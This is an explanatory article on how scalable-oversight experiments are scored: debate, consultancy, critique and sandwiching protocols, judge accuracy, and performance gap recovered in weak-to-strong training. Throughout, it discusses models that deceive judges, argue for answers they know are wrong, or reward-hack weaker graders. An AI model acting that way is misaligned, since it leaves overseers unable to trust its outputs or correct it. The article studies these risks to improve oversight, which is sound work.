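# Metrics for measuring progress in scalable oversight

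## What an oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The supervision may consist of labels, rewards or written criticism. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) says this supervision must stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

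The problem comes from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model toward outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful without necessarily making them truthful. Many proposed remedies use AI to help the rater, for instance by having a second model point out flaws in the first one's work.

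Testing such a remedy requires someone who knows the right answers, but nobody will know them in the situations where the remedy is most needed. Researchers therefore use questions they can already answer and withhold the answers from the judge, the person or weaker model that gives the verdict. A stronger model helps the judge under a fixed procedure, called a protocol, and the researchers then check the verdicts against the known answers.

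Experimenters also have to make sure that the judge is at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, while the human debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations. The judges began with little idea which answer was right, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought that hiding a text was too artificial, since future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning and factual knowledge. They added tasks in mathematics, logic and science on which the judge sees everything but is a weaker model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did the same with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In one of their pairings, the stronger model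 solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own, and the judge solved 12.5%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead chose subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, and recruited 507 human judges.

Results obtained with one of these handicaps can't be assumed to hold for another. When the judge has not read the story, a protocol can help simply by passing along the relevant passage, which gives little reason to think it would help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it. Results also can't be assumed to carry over between human and model judges. Models are easy to use at scale (Kenton and colleagues generated about five million model outputs for their study), but Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's verdicts and, in most settings, brought weaker models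 no comparable gain.

The best-known experimental design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Cotra's example was health advice, where a language model may have absorbed more medical knowledge than the average member of an internet forum but less than a doctor. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight technique being tested. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. The experts' own performance is the ceiling against which researchers measure any gain. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A user who lacks the expertise to check the result guides a model in writing a product's requirements, and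 an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document.

Many experiments use an answer key but no experts, so they need another way to set the ceiling. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave a model judge the full story and treated its accuracy as a reasonable upper bound for judges who could not read it. Studies that train a model on the judge's verdicts can set the ceiling with a second model trained on the true labels.

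### What the judge gets to see

The protocols differ mainly in how much information the judge receives and from whom. At minimum, the judge works alone and sees only the question and the possible answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge. It gives a floor for the other results and, when the judge is a model, helps show whether the test questions were in its training data.

In a slightly richer condition, the judge sees one proposed answer and has to accept or reject it. The judge now checks a solution instead of solving the problem, which may be easier or harder depending on the task. Elasky and colleagues regard this condition as the closest match to simply using a language model as a grader in training, where the grader sees an answer but no argument about it.

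Consultancy adds a single model, the consultant, that argues for one answer. In most versions the judge can ask it questions. In random consultancy, the consultant is assigned an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this arrangement as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the judge has no reason to trust the expert. The even split also makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues get the same balance by running every question twice, once for each answer.

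In open consultancy, the model chooses which side to argue. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, recommended it over random consultancy as a baseline for debate, though researchers still dispute which comparison is fair. Roger argued that if training rewards a model for being convincing, and true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, then even a model that would prefer to deceive does best by picking the true answer. The argument depends on that training, which Kenton and colleagues left out when they tested a simpler version. They reused their random consultancy sessions, keeping only those in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have given anyway.

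When the model's side is assigned at random, a judge who always agrees with it is right half the time. Under open consultancy, where the model chooses its side, that judge is right as often as the model is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied open consultancy in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. A participant could therefore match the model's accuracy without evaluating anything. Random assignment removes this incentive, so researchers can't use it to study how people behave when they have good reason to defer.

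In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. In the version of Khan and colleagues, two debaters write for three rounds and see each other's arguments only after each round ends. Debaters get 150 words per argument and consultants get 300, so that the judge reads about the same amount under either protocol. A tool marks the quotations that match the story word for word, and the judge is told to trust only those. Kenton and colleagues also define an open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose it.

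A single critique takes less work than a longer exchange: one model answers, another comments on the answer once, and the judge decides. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people model-written critiques. With this help, the share of model-written answers in which people found something to criticize rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The lower ratings show that the readers became harsher, but not necessarily more accurate. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the answer as well as attack it, and found that one critique gave most of the benefit of a longer exchange.

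The kind of help a judge receives can matter as much as the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its own explanation, label and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose the judge has to accept or reject a single answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, language models audit another assistant's restaurant recommendations. A customer wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and a modest bill. Le Sel meets all three criteria. Chateau West is too expensive, and a reviewer complains of an $80 meal in one of the reviews given to the judge. Depending on which restaurant the assistant recommends, the judge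 can be right by accepting Le Sel or rejecting Chateau West, or wrong by rejecting Le Sel or accepting Chateau West.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts is a false positive, and a correct answer that the judge rejects is a false negative. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive result, so their "false alarms" are false negatives here.) As Elasky and colleagues note, if a developer trains on the verdicts, a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward that the model had earned.

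Measuring a protocol's effect on a judge requires all four counts, because a judge can become more suspicious without getting better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they attached increasingly long accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked its recommendation. Their judges caught nearly every bad recommendation throughout, perhaps because the decisive review was always visible. But the most susceptible of the five models went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%.

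When the judge picks between two answers, choosing one means rejecting the other, so each verdict is recorded only as right or wrong. To separate the four outcomes, researchers also need to know which answer the stronger model would have given. Kenton and colleagues could therefore split the results of open consultancy and open debate by whether the model had chosen correctly, and measure separately how well the judge recognized the model's mistakes.

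### An invented experiment

The following figures are invented. They describe one small experiment, simple enough to score by hand in different ways.

A model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. A judge who does not know the true answers accepts or rejects each of the model's answers under three conditions. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the answer. In the second, the model also explains why its answer is right, which amounts to open consultancy without questions from the judge. In the third, the judge sees the answer and another model's critique of it instead of an explanation. An expert then judges the same 1,000 answers to set the ceiling for the judge's performance.

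| Invented condition | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Judge, answer only | 630 | 70 | 210 | 90 |
| Judge, answer and explanation | 693 | 7 | 255 | 45 |
| Judge, answer and critique | 581 | 119 | 150 | 150 |
| Expert | 644 | 56 | 24 | 276 |

With the explanation, the judge accepts 63 more correct answers and 45 more wrong ones than with the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues observed the same tendency in real consultancies, which raised agreement with the model whether or not it was right. With the invented critique, the judge rejects 60 more wrong answers but also 49 more correct ones. Elasky and colleagues found a better result in the pairings where debate helped, as false positives fell and false negatives stayed roughly the same. Even the expert makes 80 mistakes, so the ceiling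 is below perfect accuracy.

Whether the explanation or the critique counts as the better protocol depends on what a score is for, and researchers disagree about that. The obvious choice is to score the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, since verdicts are what a protocol produces. A study with an expert can also measure how much of the gap to expert accuracy the protocol closes. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to judging protocols by accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's fairly truthful models and a weak judge, its accuracy would be hard to beat, even though it involves no oversight. They propose measuring the model's incentive to be truthful, meaning how much better it does with the judge when it argues for the truth than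 when it argues for a falsehood. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model on the judge's verdicts and measure how well the trained model solves problems, using the true answers only for measurement.

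## The case for scoring the judge's accuracy

The simplest way to score a protocol is to count how often the judge is right with it and without it. Researchers work out the share of correct verdicts in each condition and subtract:

gain = assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy

A judge who gets 60 questions in 100 right alone and 75 with help has gained 15 percentage points.

The main argument for this score is that an overseer's purpose is to reach correct verdicts. A developer may use a verdict as a training reward or as grounds for releasing code, and a wrong verdict does damage in either case, however careful the procedure behind it was. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the goal as using language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Measuring how much assistance improves a judge's accuracy is about as close to that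 goal as a small experiment can get.

The score also needs few assumptions. It doesn't require training a model or guessing how a dishonest one would behave, and debates, chats and pages of search results can all be compared on the same scale. Subtracting the judge's unaided score removes what the judge already knew, at least on average. People outside the field can use the result too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Those with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy and speed are roughly what a court would want to know about when deciding whether to adopt the assistant.

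In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the usual reason for treating accuracy on questions that experts can already answer as a guide to questions that they can't. If a protocol brings non-experts up to expert level, that is some evidence that experts using the same protocol could get reliable answers beyond their own level. This is an extrapolation, but any score computed on today's questions needs a similar one. Michael also says that accurate judges are only a step toward the real aim of training models to be truthful.

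### Three comparisons

Assisted accuracy needs a baseline, and there are three candidates that are easy to confuse. Comparing it with the unaided judge's accuracy shows whether the help worked. Comparing it with the model's accuracy shows whether the judge contributed anything, since anyone could match the model by copying its answers. Comparing it with experts' accuracy shows how much room for improvement remains.

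A protocol can raise the judge's accuracy and still leave it below the model's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's prediction. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so letting people make the final decision lowered accuracy by 4 points. When the same experimenters used this design for identifying birds in photographs, people with the AI were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

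The hotel reviews were closer to the average case. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put results from different tasks into one analysis, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, a medium to large improvement (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Depending on the comparison, someone could cite the same experiments to show that AI helps people decide or that people and AI should not decide together.

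When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination of the two outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which mostly concerns tasks where the model is better. However, the experiments are old for the field, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

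In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the accuracy of a person working with an AI depends on how capable the AI is, how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and how the person combines the two. Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly is at least as accurate as either source alone. But someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent, or misjudges how far to trust the AI, can be less accurate than the AI alone, or even than they would have been unaided. For such a person, a more capable AI can sometimes make the pair less accurate.

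A protocol may be worth keeping even if its judge is less accurate than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues say that beating the unaided person can be a sensible goal where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or where the AI does not share human values. Oversight is such a case almost by definition, because developers who could rely on the model's answers would not need a judge. But a judge who does worse than the model on the test questions has, on balance, replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and anyone proposing the protocol should have to explain why it would do better elsewhere.

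### Two early results

Bowman and colleagues made all three comparisons in 2022, with a model far weaker than today's. People could chat freely with the model before choosing one of four answers. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story properly. A data-labeling company recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

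| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people scored 18 points higher on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the stories. They beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks but were still about 15 points below the experts, who for the stories were readers without a time limit. This was an encouraging result for such a simple protocol.

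The averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did far better alone than the others (84% on the exams, 89% on the stories) and beat the model. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistance fails to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not. This seems to have mattered little, as accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

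The size of the gain also depends on how the results are reported. If the four people vote, with confident answers counting for more, the gain on the exam questions shrinks from 18 points to 12, because voting also improves the unaided score. The gain on the stories grows from 28 points to 36.

A more serious doubt concerns how the participants beat the model. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people had sent fewer messages when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they did not consult the model at all. There was no such pattern on the stories, where people had little prior knowledge to draw on. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. The message counts are weak evidence for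 this, since hard questions probably take longer anyway, but a rough calculation shows how much the strategy could raise scores. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest at one in four, they would get the observed unaided score of 57%. If they took the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation is generous, because questions that people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model as well. Still, it shows that people could beat both their own score and the model's without being able to spot a mistake on any question they couldn't already answer. That advantage disappears as models come to know nearly everything the judge knows.

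They then ran a similar experiment with 192 people and specialized two-choice questions, chosen so that people alone would do little better than chance. After chatting with a model, participants were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In a larger experiment, participants saw the model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They averaged 74%, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up. Copying the model's answers would again have given them 75%.

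Michael and colleagues (2023) left less room for prior knowledge, since their judges had not read the stories and began close to 50/50. They tested whether debate would bring the judges closer to the truth than consultancy. Nineteen people took part, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation from the story, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

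Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, gains of about 34 and 24 points over a starting point of 50%. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 and 68% of the length. They revealed less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%, which helps rule out the possibility that judges were more accurate in debates because they had read more of it.

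The advantage of debate over consultancy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also developed the consultancy condition in June, four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over the period. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, with no detectable difference. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence about debates between skilled people, but later studies had to test whether models could argue well enough to get the same benefit.

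### Scoring the invented experiment

In the invented experiment described earlier, the judge who sees only the answer is right 630 + 90 = 720 times in 1,000.

| Invented condition | Accuracy | Compared with answer only | Compared with accepting everything | Compared with expert |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Accept everything | 70.0% | −2.0 | 0.0 | −22.0 |
| Judge, answer only | 72.0% | 0.0 | +2.0 | −20.0 |
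| Judge, answer and explanation | 73.8% | +1.8 | +3.8 | −18.2 |
| Judge, answer and critique | 73.1% | +1.1 | +3.1 | −18.9 |

With either kind of help, the judge is more accurate than the unaided judge and the model alone, whose accuracy equals that of accepting every answer. By this score, the explanation is better than the critique by 0.7 points. But the judge who reads the explanation accepts 948 of the 1,000 answers and catches only 45 of the 300 wrong ones, while the judge who reads the critique catches 150.

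*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a real experiment. It used 3,957 tasks, such as recognizing deception or an unsafe plan, and took the most common answer of three people on each. Without help, these panels were right 62.5% of the time. In one condition, Google's Gemini model broke each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident of, and left people to review them and do the rest. Accuracy rose to 64.5%. But on the tasks that Gemini had got wrong alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the assistance caused these differences. If it did, people became slightly more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which oversight is meant to catch.

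### A judge who always believes the model

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme example of this, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the model. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would score above 90%. If a later model began to lie, the same judge would accept every lie. Judge accuracy therefore depends on both how well the protocol works and how truthful the model is.

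The problem gets worse as models improve. The expert in the invented experiment accepts 92% of correct answers and rejects 92% of wrong ones. If the model were right 95% of the time, the expert would still score 92%, but a judge who accepted every answer would score 95%.

One reply is to require a comparison with the model alone. OpenTrust matches the model's accuracy by construction, so it can never show a gain, but some real systems do. Jain and colleagues had an AI check 1,918 factual claims. It was right on 87.7% of them, while individual people were right on 75.1%. They kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and gave people the remaining 280 claims, along with search results and evidence but no verdict from the AI. The combined accuracy was 91.3%.

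The more accurate the model, the less room there is to beat it, and a judge can match its accuracy by agreeing with it when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. On a test set of 122 questions, that difference is less than one question. Most of the improvement came on questions that the model had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, people improved by 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance.

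Another reply is to assign the model's answer at random, as Michael and colleagues did, so that a judge who always believes it scores 50%. This would change the result of the invented experiment. If half of the answers were wrong and the judge accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the judge would score 66.5% with the critique but 57% with the explanation, which is below the 60% with the answer alone.

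One drawback of random assignment is that the model has to argue for answers it would not have chosen, and it may do so badly. In the consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues think judges may have recognized the wrong answer by catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie. A model that had learned to deceive would presumably lie better, so high accuracy in this setting could be falsely reassuring. Random assignment also means the score no longer estimates how often verdicts would be right in ordinary use, where most answers are correct and judges know it.

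Researchers can avoid the play-acting by choosing questions that the model often gets wrong, so that the wrong answers are ones it really gives. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which the model scored below 70%. Suitable questions get harder to find as models improve, because they also need answer keys that people can trust. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets and kept eight, and near-perfect scores by the model were a common reason for rejection. Xu and colleagues excluded a set of factual questions on which the model scored 98.3%, and their low-confidence selection left them with 191 of 1,886 questions.

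When a model gets a hard question wrong, it's usually because it doesn't know the answer, in which case it may have little to offer a judge who doesn't know either. Overseers worry more about a model that knows the right answer and argues for another. Randomly assigning the answer a model must argue for comes closer to that situation, even if the model lies badly.

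## The case for scoring the share of the expert gap closed

A gain of five percentage points is impressive if the judge started ten points below the experts and modest if the judge started forty points below them. The raw gain is the same in both cases. Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the gain by the distance the judge had to cover:

PGR = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling − unaided accuracy)

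A PGR of 0 means the help made no difference, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means the judge reached the ceiling. The five-point gain is a PGR of 50% if the gap is ten points and 12.5% if it is forty.

Scoring the share of the expert gap closed is most useful for comparing tasks. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, chatting with a model closed 55% of the gap between people and experts on exam questions and 63% on timed story questions. The raw gains in accuracy were much further apart, at 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories, but people had more room to improve on the stories because they started lower and the experts scored higher there.

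*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gives a similar reason for dividing by the gap: a skill that starts lower will gain more raw points for the same effort. The experimenters also tracked a second skill that started about as low, and credited their training with helping the weak skill in particular only if that skill closed more of its gap than the second one did. This precaution is sensible because equal shares of a gap are not necessarily equally hard to close. The last few points below a ceiling may come from the hardest questions.

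PGR also fits the purpose of scalable oversight, because developers want to know how much of a model's ability they can still use when nobody can supply expert labels. A PGR of 100% means the model performs as well on that task as it would with expert labels, while a PGR near 0 means it performs little better than its weaker supervisor.

### Training strong models on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, introduced PGR in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had no judge who gets help before giving a verdict. A small model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger model, the student, learned from its labels. This required three scores:

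- The weak score is the accuracy of the small model, after training on true labels for part of the data.
- The student score is the accuracy of the large model after training on labels that the small model produced for the rest.
- The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on true labels.

PGR is then (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large model may already be able to do the task and only need to learn which task it is supposed to do. It could then correctly answer questions that its supervisor had labeled wrongly.

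The results varied greatly by task. On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a roughly GPT-2-level model. In reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. This low figure matters because RLHF trains models against such reward models. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

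Burns and colleagues also found ways to raise PGR. One was a confidence loss, a training term that encourages the student to keep its confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, they first trained the student on the ChatGPT conversations without the human ratings, which added 10 to 20 points to PGR. This step also improved models trained on true labels, so they applied it to the ceiling model too, to avoid overstating the gain.

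EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, there was no gap to measure because all three models were nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this was weak evidence of a general benefit (p = 0.135). None of the group's other training changes helped consistently. These findings are consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues saw the large improvements when the student was far bigger than its supervisor.

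A higher PGR does not necessarily mean a better student. In a small test on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer models. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The second student was more accurate and improved more on its supervisor, by 7.6 points against 4.1, so it would be the better choice for practical use. But it fell almost 11 points short of what it could do with true labels, which is the kind of shortfall PGR is meant to measure.

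### How a 2-point gain becomes 45%

In the invented experiment, the judge is right 72% of the time alone and the expert 92% of the time, so the gap is 20 points. The explanation adds 1.8 points, a PGR of 9%, and the critique adds 1.1 points, a PGR of 5.5%. These percentages show that neither kind of help brings the judge close to the expert. PGR ranks the two in the same order as the raw gains do, because both gains are divided by the same gap. It also has the weaknesses of the accuracy score used to calculate it. With balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, the critique would score higher than the explanation.

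A small gap has the opposite effect and makes a gain look large. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. At its peak, the model solved 72.63% of the test problems after ordinary training and 74.74% after training with debate. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.30%. The PGR is therefore

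(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute effect is small, and they give more weight to how long the model kept its peak accuracy. However, their abstract gives the 45% but not the 2 points.

They also report the lower end of a 95% interval for each of the three accuracies, but no interval for the ratio. Changing one score at a time shows how sensitive the ratio is to each.

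| Scores used in the calculation | PGR |
| --- | ---: |
| All three as reported | 45% |
| Debate at its lower bound (73.69%) | 23% |
| Ordinary training at its lower bound (71.74%) | 54% |
| Ceiling at its lower bound (75.85%) | 66% |

If the three errors are independent and the intervals roughly symmetric, a 95% interval for the PGR runs from about 17% to 79%. Debate very probably raised peak accuracy (Kenton and colleagues put the probability at 99.87%), but their data are consistent with it closing anywhere from a fifth to three quarters of the gap.

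Even that interval is probably too narrow. Kenton and colleagues treated every attempted solution as an independent trial, although attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, and they acknowledge that this makes their statistics overconfident. They also trained the ceiling model only once, whereas they ran ordinary training three times and debate training four times. Another run could have produced a different ceiling, and because the gap is only 4.67 points, a one-point shift would matter.

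The 45% also isn't directly comparable with the percentages from Burns and colleagues, because Kenton and colleagues measured the gap from the score of the model that had ordinary training, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the supervisor's own score. The judge in the debate experiment got 66.7% of the test problems right when it tried to solve them itself. Measured from that score, ordinary training closed 56% of the gap and debate closed 76%. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers need to know which one produced the figure.

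### Small gaps and low ceilings

On a test of 500 questions, each question is worth 0.2 points of accuracy. One more correct answer from the student raises PGR by half a point if the gap is 40 points, but by 2.4 points if the gap is 8.2.

The smaller gap comes from a real experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). Shi, Cheng and colleagues had small models write solutions to mathematics problems and kept those where enough of a model's ten attempts gave the same answer (as few as three in some experiments). They trained a large model on these solutions, had it answer the harder questions they had left out, and then trained a fresh copy on both sets. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a DeepSeek student scored 21.8%, its supervisor 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%, so PGR was 127%. On a set of 5,000 problems, the student scored 20.9%, less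 than a point lower, but PGR fell to 107% because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 10.8 points instead of 8.2. With a simpler version of the method, PGR fell from 120% to 99%, which means the student scored just below the ceiling model on the larger set.

Scores above 100% are possible because the ceiling is the score of another trained model, not the highest score any model could achieve. It depends on the training data, the settings and luck. On grade-school problems, a Llama student of Shi and colleagues scored 81.50% and the ceiling model scored 80.36%. Since the gap was only 5.6 points, PGR came to 120.5%. The student solved 15 more of the 1,319 problems than the ceiling model, which could easily be chance. The full method beat the ceiling with all four of the filters they list, but all four comparisons used the same ceiling score. If that score was low by chance, it raised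 all four PGR scores.

A ceiling can also be too low because the "true" labels are poor, a particular risk with human preferences because people make mistakes and disagree. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares models trained on human preferences with models trained on the preferences of a much smaller model. Across four subjects, including baking and philosophy, training on human labels gave an average score of 53.9. Training on the small model's labels gave 55.8, and giving more weight to its confident labels gave 56.6. Another model did the scoring, so these figures may partly reflect its biases, but human labels would still have made a poor ceiling here.

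Negative values mean the student did worse than its supervisor. Shi and colleagues got a PGR of −6% on grade-school problems when they trained a student on bare answers instead of worked solutions. The student scored 13.6%, against 14.6% for the supervisor. The sign is informative here, but the size may not be. A student that scores one point below its supervisor has a PGR of −10% if the gap is ten points and −100% if the gap is one point. If the ceiling model scores below the supervisor, however, the denominator is negative, and a student that improves on its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

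Extreme values like these can distort an average. Suppose a student gains 20 points of a 40-point gap on one task and loses a point on another task with a one-point gap. The PGRs are 50% and −100%, and their average is −25%. Yet over both tasks, the student gained 19 of the 41 points available, or 46%. Burns and colleagues reported medians across their language tasks, which limits the effect of a few extreme values but doesn't show how bad the worst results were. On one of EleutherAI's graphs, some extremely low PGRs lie outside the plotted range.

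### What the student could already do

Even a precise PGR does not show that the weak labels caused the student's performance. The formula compares the student with its supervisor, so the score includes anything the student could do before training on those labels.

Burns and colleagues checked this on the chess puzzles by asking the models to choose moves without any training on puzzles. This was a demanding comparison because the models had already been trained on many chess games. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without puzzle training. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also showed models five correctly labeled examples instead of training them. For the largest models, this worked about as well as ordinary training on weak labels, although training with the confidence loss was still generally better. A study that reports PGR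 should therefore include the untrained student's score with the best prompt the researchers can find.

PGR also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels that had the same number of errors in different places, and PGR varied widely between them. Random errors did little harm because they gave the student no pattern to learn, while predictable errors did more. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's opinion into every question so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR dropped to about zero with ordinary training and 5% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

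Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and future ones may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues warn that such a model might reproduce its supervisor's errors, and that their own results may therefore be too optimistic. This is probably the most important reason not to read today's PGRs as forecasts.

### Making the ratio safer to use

Most of the measurement problems have fairly simple remedies. One is to publish the weak, student and ceiling scores alongside PGR. Readers can then see how large the gap was and recalculate PGR from a different floor, as they could with the figures from Kenton and colleagues.

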